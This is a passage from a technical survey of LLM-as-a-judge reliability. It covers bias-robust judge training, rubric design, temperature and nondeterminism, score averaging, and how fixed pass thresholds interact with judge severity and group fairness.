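Training can change how a judge responds to a cue even when the cue stays in the text. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which measures 12 biases, including length, position, citations, gender and race, but not politics or culture. Each test starts with a pair of answers, one of which people have chosen as better. The researchers then add a cue that might mislead the judge, such as confident wording in the worse answer or "I am a woman" at the start of the better one. The bias rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the cue is added.

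To train a judge, the researchers had GPT-4o write plausible but wrong answers that contained the misleading cues. They trained the judge first on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning and then on pairs of answers, with a reward for each correct verdict. The bias rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the misleading answers reduced it only to 20.7%, so most of the improvement depended on those answers.

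The judge seems to have partly learned to distrust the cues. Training raised its accuracy from 61.4% to 77.4% on the altered pairs, but only from 71.8% to 72.1% on the original ones. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. In training, cues such as citations and confident wording appeared in the wrong answers, as they do in most of the tests, so the judge could use them as evidence against an answer. A judge that does this might mark down a correct essay because it cites its sources.

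The gender and race results need to be examined separately for the same reason. The wrong answers in training also contained identity cues, so the judge could have learned to penalise those cues as well. The tests put identity cues in the better answer, so they would detect this, but the paper reports only a combined bias rate after training.

Too much of this training also made the judge less accurate in general. Its agreement with the correct labels on a general benchmark was 60.7% when the training data had one pair containing a misleading answer for every four ordinary pairs, but 53.2% when it had equal numbers of both. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) also trained a judge to follow rubrics and resist irrelevant cues, and reports lower bias for selected cues such as position, length and format. A developer who wants to reduce political bias would have to decide which political differences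 are irrelevant to quality, and then train the judge on examples of them.

### Narrow rubrics and generated metrics

Leaving part of the construct out of a rubric can make scores more reliable, but it reduces their content validity. If a rubric only counts an essay's sources, judges will nearly always agree, and the essay's politics will hardly affect the score. But the score won't reflect whether the sources support the argument, and writers can raise it by adding irrelevant sources.

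More criteria can cover more of the construct, but evaluators have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose one essay gets a 5 for evidence and a 3 for clarity, and another gets a 3 and a 5. With equal weights, they tie at 4. If evidence counts for 70%, they score 4.4 and 3.6. Neither weighting is correct for every use, so evaluators should choose weights that suit the intended use before they see any scores.

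LaQual's generated metrics can be specific to each kind of app. A single rubric for all apps would need broader criteria, such as helpfulness, that leave more to the judge's interpretation. But generated metrics are standardised only within a scenario. A 4 for a legal app and a 4 for a travel planner come from different criteria, so they don't show that the apps are equally good. Wang and colleagues also observe that the judge uses the scale differently for different metrics. Scores for legal accuracy are close to yes-or-no, while scores for how well a trip suits the user spread more widely.

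The choice of metrics can also change a ranking. Suppose two travel apps have these scores:

| Metric | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the user's needs | 4 | 4 |
| Logic of the itinerary | 4 | 5 |
| Content innovation | 5 | 3 |
| Value for money | 3 | 5 |

On the first three metrics, the ones LaQual generated, App A averages 4.33 and App B 4. If the model had generated "value for money" instead of "content innovation", App A would average 3.67 and App B 4.67. The paper's comparison with human raters can't show which set is better, because the raters had to use LaQual's metrics. LaQual's instructions also require metrics based "entirely on subjective quality assessments" of the text, and people from different groups are most likely to disagree on these judgements.

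A store could combine the two approaches by scoring every app on a few fixed criteria and adding others for each scenario. People who use that kind of app could review the added criteria before scoring starts, and the store could then apply them unchanged to every app in the scenario. It would compare apps from different scenarios, such as legal apps and travel planners, only on the fixed criteria.

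## Zero-temperature decoding

LaQual's remaining remedy for bias is to run the judge at temperature zero. Temperature affects only the step that turns the model's probabilities into a score. Setting it to zero can make scores more repeatable, but it doesn't remove any preference for one kind of text, because that preference is already in the probabilities.

### How temperature changes a score

Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token i a number zᵢ, called a logit. The temperature T determines how the logits become probabilities:

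P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing by a small T stretches the differences between the logits, so the most likely token gains probability. As T approaches 0, that token's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which researchers call greedy decoding.

Suppose a judge at temperature 1 gives a travel plan a 3 with probability 0.45, a 4 with probability 0.40 and a 5 with probability 0.15. The table shows what happens at lower temperatures.

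| Temperature | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.416 | 0.058 | 3.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.000 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

At temperature zero the plan gets a 3 every time, although the original probability of a higher score was 0.55. The average falls because the most likely score is also the lowest of the three. If the most likely score had been the 5, lowering the temperature would have raised the average. A judge's severity can therefore depend on its temperature. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) found that language models gave students significantly higher scores at a high temperature, so scores from different temperatures aren't directly comparable.

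### Why zero temperature doesn't remove bias

In the error model, zero temperature reduces only the random error. Take two essays that differ only in the author's name. The judge gives one essay a 4 with probability 0.52 and the other a 4 with probability 0.48, and otherwise it gives a 3. Over many sampled scores, the averages are

0.52 × 4 + 0.48 × 3 = 3.52

0.48 × 4 + 0.52 × 3 = 3.48

The name makes a difference of 0.04 points, but at temperature zero the essays get a 4 and a 3, a full point apart. This gap appears on every run, so an evaluator could mistake it for a real difference in quality.

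A test at temperature zero can also miss a bias ten times as large as the one in the first example. If the probabilities of a 4 are 0.95 and 0.55, the average scores are 3.95 and 3.55, but both essays get a 4 at temperature zero.

These distortions can cancel out over a large collection of essays. If the probability of a 4 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the collection and the name always shifts it by 0.04, about 4% of the pairs will fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Those pairs differ by a full point and the rest don't differ at all, so the average gap is still 0.04, but all of the bias falls on about one writer in 25.

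A finer scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers rose from 17% to 20%. The probability-weighted average score still picked the better answer in 73% of those ties.

Experiments also suggest that lower temperatures leave systematic errors in place. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. They measured how often the verdict depended on the order and how far the verdicts contradicted each other, such as by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither measure changed much between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9, though they didn't test zero. In the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, Llama's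 and Gemini's agreement with human scores was also nearly the same at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, separated the two kinds of error more clearly. They prompted a language model to write replies at seven levels of flattery, and a judge scored how much each reply flattered the user. Repeated scores for the same reply had a spread of 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. The correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended levels stayed near 0.88 throughout. None of these studies measured political or social bias at different temperatures, but their results fit the expectation that temperature mainly changes the spread of repeated scores.

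### Why hosted models still vary at zero

At temperature zero, a judge should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. On a commercial service it often doesn't, largely because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

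*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical account from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that is fast for that batch size. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so a judge's score can depend on that too.

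To test this, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, which all shared the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

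Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, its accuracy didn't vary.

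Rounding changes the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A shift of that size could change a judge's score from 4 to 3 when the 4 had a probability of 0.52. Judges that write out their reasoning may be especially vulnerable, because one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning and the final score.

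The two sources disagree about what changes the order of additions. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of calculations that run in parallel on a chip. Thinking Machines rejects this as the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and hardware, so their measurements fit either explanation.

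Another possible cause is expert routing. Many large models contain groups of sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. If other users' requests affect which experts process a token, they can change the reply. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) mentions this possibility but doesn't test it. Qwen3-235B also uses expert routing, yet its replies became identical once its computations no longer depended on batch size. Routing therefore added no variation of its own in that test, though commercial services may route tokens differently.

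### How often verdicts change

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how much more consistent a judge's verdicts are at zero temperature. Two OpenAI judges compared the same pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1 and ten times at zero. The flip rate, the share of runs whose verdict differs from the judge's most common one, fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts would probably change less often on a typical mix of pairs.

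The paper attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching, but it also randomised the order of the answers between runs. A judge that always chose the first answer would then flip in about half the runs, even if its replies were repeatable. GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 50% on one task at temperature zero, the rate this position bias would produce. Some of the remaining 7.9% may therefore come from bias that zero temperature can't remove.

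Ayyagari avoided this problem by keeping the order fixed. Four judges on Google's cloud platform each scored the same answers from ten models ten times, at temperature zero and with the judge's version unchanged. In the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 benchmarks, the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. In MT-Bench, it scored answers separately. A flip there means a change in which of two models scored higher on a question, including a change to or from a tie.

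| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, initial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, because Ayyagari's flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree. If a judge gives one verdict in seven of ten runs and another in the other three, the flip rate is 30% by the earlier definition and 47% by Ayyagari's.

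Gemini's verdict changed at least once in only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and in those, two runs of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time. Haiku may be less stable than it looks, because the platform could have returned stored replies to repeated prompts. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance available, so its stability may differ in normal use.

Most of this variation averaged out in the Arena-Hard rankings. Each judge's top model stayed the same in all ten runs, and so did Gemini's top three and top five. But Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five in 53%. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when models are close. Haiku changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but its top five differed in at least 36% of the pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

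A perfectly repeatable judge would still leave most of the uncertainty in these rankings. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically. When Ayyagari removed the variation between runs from the calculation, six pairs were still too close, because a different sample of prompts could have changed the order. The judges also differed in severity, with average MT-Bench scores for the same answers ranging from 7.64 for Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 for Gemini.

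### Averaging several scores

Averaging several sampled scores seems to match human ratings better than zero-temperature decoding. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested this on BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of tasks with detailed rubrics. The table shows the correlation with human scores.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One score at temperature zero | 0.635 | 0.593 |
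| Most common of five sampled scores | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Average of five sampled scores | 0.666 | 0.641 |

An average can express a judgement between two levels, such as 4.5, while the other methods can only give a whole number. The gain from averaging is modest compared with the effect of a good rubric. Removing the scoring criteria lowered the correlation for GPT-4o's averaged scores from 0.666 to 0.591. The study covers only two judges and English text, but the newer *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging over a judge's score probabilities usually beats taking a single score.

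Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested a more recent judge, GPT-5.4, on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and was counted as right only if the correct answer scored higher than all the others. With one score per answer, it was right about 72% of the time at any temperature. With eight scores per answer, it was right 81.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 77.1% at temperature 0.

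Averaging eight scores helped even at temperature zero, which shows that the judge's scores still varied, because averaging identical scores would have changed nothing. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties, which counted as errors. At temperature 1, averaging reduced the share of prompts that ended in a tie from 20.4% to 4.5%. The gain would probably be smaller if ties received partial credit.

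Eight scores cost only about five times as much as one because the provider charged for the prompt once per answer. Most of the improvement came from the first three scores. Averaging eight scores from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was also a cheap alternative, reaching 79.2% accuracy for 1.2 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score.

Averaging doesn't remove bias either. The two essays with different author names still average 3.52 and 3.48, however many scores the evaluator collects.

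### Choosing a setting

The main reasons to use zero temperature are reproducibility and cost. If a store refuses to list an app because of its score, the developer can reasonably expect a second run to give the same result. When a team changes its app and the score falls, a repeatable judge makes it easier to tell whether the change caused the drop. Scoring each answer once is also cheaper than scoring it several times, which matters when a store has thousands of apps to assess.

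Evaluators can get closer to full reproducibility by running an open judge model themselves, as they could with LaQual's Qwen-32B, and using 32-bit arithmetic or software that removes the effect of batch size. On a hosted service, they can save every reply and publish the average score with its margin of error. Someone who repeats the evaluation should then get a similar average, though not identical replies.

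Detecting a small bias in one pair of texts by repeated sampling takes many scores. For the essays with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, each sampled score has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so estimating the 0.04 gap with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 1,250 scores per essay. Token probabilities show the same gap with one call per essay, if the provider makes them available and the judge doesn't reason before scoring. If the judge does reason first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the evaluator needs several runs. Using many matched pairs also reduces the number of scores needed for each pair.

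A bias test should use the same temperature as the real evaluation. If an app store gives apps whole-number scores at temperature zero, it can't tell from a difference of 0.04 in the sampled averages which developers will lose a full point.

Some models don't let evaluators set the temperature. OpenAI's original GPT-5, for example, accepted only the default of 1. Lail and Markham varied the temperature of GPT-5.4, but with its reasoning switched off, so their results may not apply to judges that reason before scoring. When the temperature is fixed, evaluators can still reduce random error by averaging scores from repeated runs.

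## Fixed thresholds

A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a different decision. Two travel apps that score 2.9 and 3.0 may be almost equally good, but a store with a pass mark of 3 lists only one of them. A judge's bias can affect such a decision only if the judge contributes to the score, and in many cases it doesn't.

### What thresholds do

| Use of the threshold | Example | Source of the number |
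|---|---|---|
| Admit an item to the next step | LaQual keeps apps with at least 20 views, interactions, favourites or copies. | The store's records |
| Admit an item to the next step | LaQual accepts a label if its similarity to the app's description is at least 0.7. | A program that compares meanings |
| Turn a probability into a label | Anthropic counts two replies as even-handed if the probability of that verdict is above 0.5. | The judge |
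| Band a measurement into points | LaQual gives full marks for speed from 25 tokens per second. | A clock and a token count |
| Decide pass or fail | *EverydayBench* passes results that score at least 85%. | The judge |

Wang and colleagues set LaQual's engagement threshold at 20 on at least one of four measures: views, interactions, favourites and copies. They apply it to the quarterly average after a small discount for age, so an app with 60 views after a year counts as having 14.6 and falls short on views, while a new app with 20 views reaches the threshold. One of the six travel apps that survived screening had 14 views, 36 interactions and no favourites or copies, so a threshold of 40 would have removed it.

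LaQual gives an app 5 points for speed if it generates at least 25 tokens per second, 4 for at least 20, 3 for at least 15, 2 for at least 10, and 1 for anything slower. An app that runs at 24.9 tokens per second therefore gets the same speed score as one at 20.0, and a point less than one at 25.0. Speed counts for a fifth of the final score, so a difference of 0.1 tokens per second can change the final score by 0.2 points.

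LaQual's judge scores an app's content but does not measure its engagement or speed, so a political bias in the judge can change the content score but not those measurements. The engagement threshold can still be unfair, for example to an app in a minority language, which has fewer potential users.

Pass marks usually depend directly on the judge's scores. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 77 everyday web tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. A result passes if its overall score is at least 85% and the judge gives every part at least 3 out of 5. The second condition stops an excellent itinerary from making up for a missing budget, but it also means one harsh score can fail the whole result.

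### Why correlation hides a harsh judge

Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking and the correlation with human scores unchanged, but fewer outputs reach a fixed pass mark. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the pass rate is

pass rate = 1 − Φ((threshold − average score) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Suppose the threshold is at the average. A judge that is harsher by half a standard deviation then passes 1 − Φ(0.5) = 31% of the outputs instead of 50%. The table shows how the effect depends on the position of the threshold.

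| Threshold | Original judge | Judge harsher by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the average | 84% | 69% |
| At the average | 50% | 31% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 7% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.6% |

A bias against one group has the same effect, but only on that group. If two groups write equally well and the judge marks one down by a quarter of a standard deviation, 50% of the favoured group and 40% of the other pass a threshold set at the favoured group's average. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers the pass rates to 16% and 11%. The gap shrinks from 10 to 5 percentage points, but the favoured group goes from being 1.25 times as likely to pass to about 1.5 times as likely.

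A model's pass rate under a fixed threshold can vary widely between judges. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 17 models handle 500 simulated customer-support conversations. To pass, a conversation had to score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for respecting the company's rules, and meet several other conditions. GPT-5.4 came first with all five judges, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge to 58.6% with Gemma 4. A company that required a pass rate of 50% would have accepted GPT-5.4 with two of the judges and rejected it with the other three.

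Statistical significance is also a threshold, and changing the judge can move results across it. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments. Two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (correlation 0.98), but in one set of 24 tests, 22 results were significant with the first judge and only 12 with the second. The second judge rarely gave a 0, which raised the scores of the control conversations and so reduced the differences being tested.

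### An audit of 12 essay judges

The most detailed evidence on severity comes from Veerendra Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026). Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection of school essays. Each judge scored every essay three times.

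The table shows results for six of the judges on the Portuguese essays. A negative number means the judge was harsher, on average, than the human raters.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
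| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart, but all 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Anyone choosing a judge by highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points too low on average. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, because a larger group usually has a wider range. Measured by standard deviation, which allows for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

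Several of the pre-registered hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, but the changes in ranking were no larger than chance could produce, though the test could have missed small effects. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not accurate enough. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two human raters were from each other.

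In an exploratory analysis that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli then tested how the judge's severity affects which Portuguese essays reach a pass mark of 600. The judge was Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models. Calibration meant adding to each score the average difference between human and judge scores, estimated from 100 essays.

| Nova Lite's scores | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | All errors |
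|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Calibrated on 100 essays | 10% | 16% | 26% |

The percentages are shares of all essays. At least 56% of the essays therefore deserved to pass, so a rule that passed every essay would have been wrong at most 44% of the time, less often than the uncalibrated judge. Calibration more than halved the errors, but adding about 148 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the pass mark from 600 to about 452, so it can't correct the judge's ranking of the essays. The remaining errors, on 26% of the essays, come mostly from disagreement about individual essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

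A single correction may also be wrong for some essays, because the judges' severity can depend on an essay's quality. On two of the four English sets, the judges scored strong essays too harshly relative to weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A correction that suits a pass mark of 400 may be too small or too large at 800.

The audit has limits that affect these figures. The Portuguese human scores come from websites that mark practice essays, with no record of who marked them, so some of the "wrong" decisions may be errors in the human scores. The judges also had to score without writing out their reasoning first. Neither collection records the writers' demographics, so the audit can't show whether a harsh judge fails some groups more often than others.

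### When the judge changes

Severity also changed whenever a newer model replaced an older one. All five changes that the audit tested were larger than chance could explain.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
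| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school kept its pass mark at 600 while switching its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the new pass mark would be equivalent to about 733 on the old judge's scale. Its students would seem to have become much worse writers, even though their essays hadn't changed. The shifts in scoring between judges had no consistent direction, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so a user can't predict the next shift from the last.

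The updates changed agreement with people as well as severity in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change, which would have made the updates hard to notice. Scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions is a more direct check. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the changes, while the 19-point change needed about 100. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays removed the apparent 133-point decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. Old versions aren't always available for such checks. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

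Benchmarks that build their scale from one judge's scores have a similar problem, because changing the judge can change a model's measured ability. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimates that the change on such a scale can be up to 0.36 logits, a unit of log odds. A shift of that size would make a model with a 50% chance of success on a task appear to have a 59% chance. *GIM* avoids this by estimating each judge's severity separately, but a new judge has to score the benchmark's tasks before it can be used.

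The facts behind an output can also change. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same results after 20 and 30 days, the average fell from 69.0% to 63.0% and then 61.4%, because web pages that the agents had cited no longer supported their claims. It is reasonable for a travel plan with outdated prices to score lower, but a result just above the 85% mark may then pass or fail depending on when it is scored.

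### Anthropic's two cut-offs

Anthropic changed a threshold in its test of political even-handedness to match another judge. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates how much a reply acknowledges opposing perspectives, from 1 (a direct argument) to 5 (so many qualifications that the position is hard to make out). The reply counts as acknowledging other views if the probabilities of a 4 and a 5 add up to more than 0.5.

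When Anthropic checked these ratings against GPT-5's, it had no access to GPT-5's token probabilities, so GPT-5 output a number instead. Anthropic then adjusted Claude's thresholds to match GPT-5's answers as closely as possible. A threshold of 0.5 worked well enough for even-handedness and refusals, but Anthropic lowered it to 0.1 for opposing perspectives. Anthropic describes this change only for the comparison with GPT-5, and the published percentages use 0.5.

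Part of the mismatch could come from comparing a probability with a chosen threshold. Suppose Claude gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.10. Its most likely rating is 4, but the probabilities of 4 and 5 add up to only 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.5 the reply doesn't count as acknowledging other views. This can't explain a threshold as low as 0.1, however. If the sum is below 0.25, the other three ratings share more than 0.75, so at least one of them is more likely than either 4 or 5. At a threshold of 0.1, some replies therefore count as acknowledging other views even though Claude's most likely rating is 3 or lower. GPT-5 seems to have applied this part of the rubric more generously than Claude.

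Matching the thresholds is reasonable for testing whether two graders pick out the same replies. If one grader counts 40% of the replies and the other 20%, they must disagree on at least 20%. Giving them similar totals removes this difference in strictness and leaves their disagreements about particular replies. Anthropic also disclosed the change, so readers can take it into account.

Matching GPT-5 doesn't show that 0.1 is the right threshold, because GPT-5 may be too generous. It also makes the two graders look more alike than they were with the original settings. Anthropic doesn't describe using separate replies to choose the threshold and to measure agreement. If it used the same replies for both, the measured agreement is probably a little too high. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* acknowledges that the two graders' thresholds can't be matched perfectly.

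To justify a threshold for the published results, Anthropic would need people, preferably from both political sides, to label a sample of replies. The choice of threshold could affect the ranking, because Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 were within four percentage points of each other on this measure. Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which would have put it below the other two, and corrected the figure 11 days later without saying what caused the error.

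### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

A threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an output is good, a the cost of passing a bad output and b the cost of failing a good one. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and failing it has an expected cost of p × b. Passing is cheaper when

p > a / (a + b)

If a store thinks listing a bad legal app is four times as harmful as leaving out a good one, it should require a probability above 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 that the app is good. For a travel planner, where the two errors might be equally bad, 0.5 is enough. Any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, even if nobody knows them exactly, so a store that uses 0.5 for legal apps is treating the errors as equally harmful, whether or not it intends to.

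The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 80% of the outputs with a probability of 0.8 are good. A judge's token probabilities often aren't accurate, and a score from 1 to 5 isn't a probability. A store can instead have people label a sample of outputs, count both kinds of error at each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.

Matching the average human score puts a judge's scores on the human scale, but the best pass mark on that scale still depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose wrongly failing an essay counts as 1 unit of harm and wrongly passing one counts as k. For every 100 essays in Sunkavalli's test, the total harm is 56 + k with the uncalibrated judge and 10 + 16k with the calibrated one. The calibrated judge results in less harm if k is below about 3.1. Above that, the uncalibrated judge results in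 less harm, even though it wrongly fails more than half of all essays.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the pass mark, so one accuracy figure isn't enough. In Zhu's test with checklists of ten statements, the judge's totals correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals. Its pass-or-fail decisions were right 96.1% of the time when an answer needed four statements to pass, but only 90.0% when it needed six. An error changes the decision only if it moves an answer across the pass mark, and this was more common at six because many answers had about five or six correct statements. The judge also credited answers with 0.46 statements too many on average, so Zhu recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

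### When one threshold treats groups unequally

A judge with no average bias can still treat two groups unequally if it is less accurate for one of them. Suppose English and Swahili travel plans all deserve a 3.5, the pass mark is 3, and the judge's average score is correct in both languages. If its random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in English and 1.0 in Swahili, it wrongly fails 16% of the English plans and 31% of the Swahili ones. Comparing average scores would show no difference between the languages.

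Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, found unequal errors of this kind in a model that predicts which school test questions a US testing programme will reject. The model was trained on past decisions rather than prompted to judge, but thresholds work the same way. It separated good and bad questions better in maths than in English. When they lowered the threshold for flagging a question from 0.5 to 0.25, the model flagged 91% of the bad maths questions and 88% of the bad English ones, but it cleared 56% of the good maths questions and only 31% of the good English ones.

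The programme had rejected 30% of its English questions and 39% of its maths questions. At these rates, the lower threshold would wrongly flag about 483 of every 1,000 English questions and 268 of every 1,000 maths questions. Maeda and Lu think this many wrong flags could be acceptable when another model writes the questions, because replacing a good question may then cost less than reviewing a bad one.

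A separate threshold for each subject could make one kind of error equally common across subjects, but usually not both. At 0.25 the model already catches nearly the same share of bad questions in both subjects. Raising the English threshold would clear more of the good English questions but would also let more bad ones through. Separate thresholds for groups of people raise further problems, because the evaluator has to know who belongs to which group, and two writers with the same score could get different results. Where possible, it is better to improve the judge for the disadvantaged group. A store can also send outputs near the threshold to human reviewers, and more of them in languages where the judge is less accurate.

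### Comparing judges at their default thresholds

Thresholds can also make the worse of two judges look better. A judge that changes its verdict easily responds to more relevant edits but also to more irrelevant ones, and moving its threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Chen and colleagues prove that comparing judges at their default thresholds can therefore be misleading.

Suppose that judge A's invariance and construct sensitivity always add up to 1, and judge B's always add up to 1.05. Judge B is better, because its invariance is 0.05 higher at any given sensitivity. But if judge A's default threshold gives it a sensitivity of 0.9 and judge B's gives it 0.1, judge A looks far more sensitive. Its higher sensitivity comes with an invariance of only 0.1, compared with 0.95 for judge B.

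Chen and colleagues recommend comparing judges over the whole range of thresholds, or at thresholds that give them the same invariance. This works even for commercial judges whose internal settings are hidden, because the evaluator can ask for a graded score and apply different thresholds to it. The comparison is less precise if a judge uses only a few distinct scores. It also doesn't help someone who has to use a judge at its default threshold, because only performance at that threshold matters to them.

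### The case for fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold lets developers know in advance what their apps have to achieve and holds every app in a category to the same rule. It also prevents whoever runs the evaluation from moving the pass mark after seeing which apps fail.

The choice of threshold could change published results considerably. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to the same questions about people with disabilities, and counted an answer as worse if its score was at least 5% lower. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers counted as worse was 85% with a 1% threshold, 58% with 5%, 30% with 10% and 12% with 20%. (The paper's main results give 45% for the same model at the 5% threshold.) The measure also leaves out answers that improved, so random variation accounts for some of the total.

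Researchers' choice of judges can depend on a threshold in the same way. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as "human-like" if its z-score, a measure of its distance from typical human raters, is between -1 and 1. Under this rule, 23 judges qualified. A limit of 0.5 would have admitted 12, and a limit of 1.96, 33. Publishing results for several thresholds, as both papers do, lets readers see how much the results depend on the threshold.

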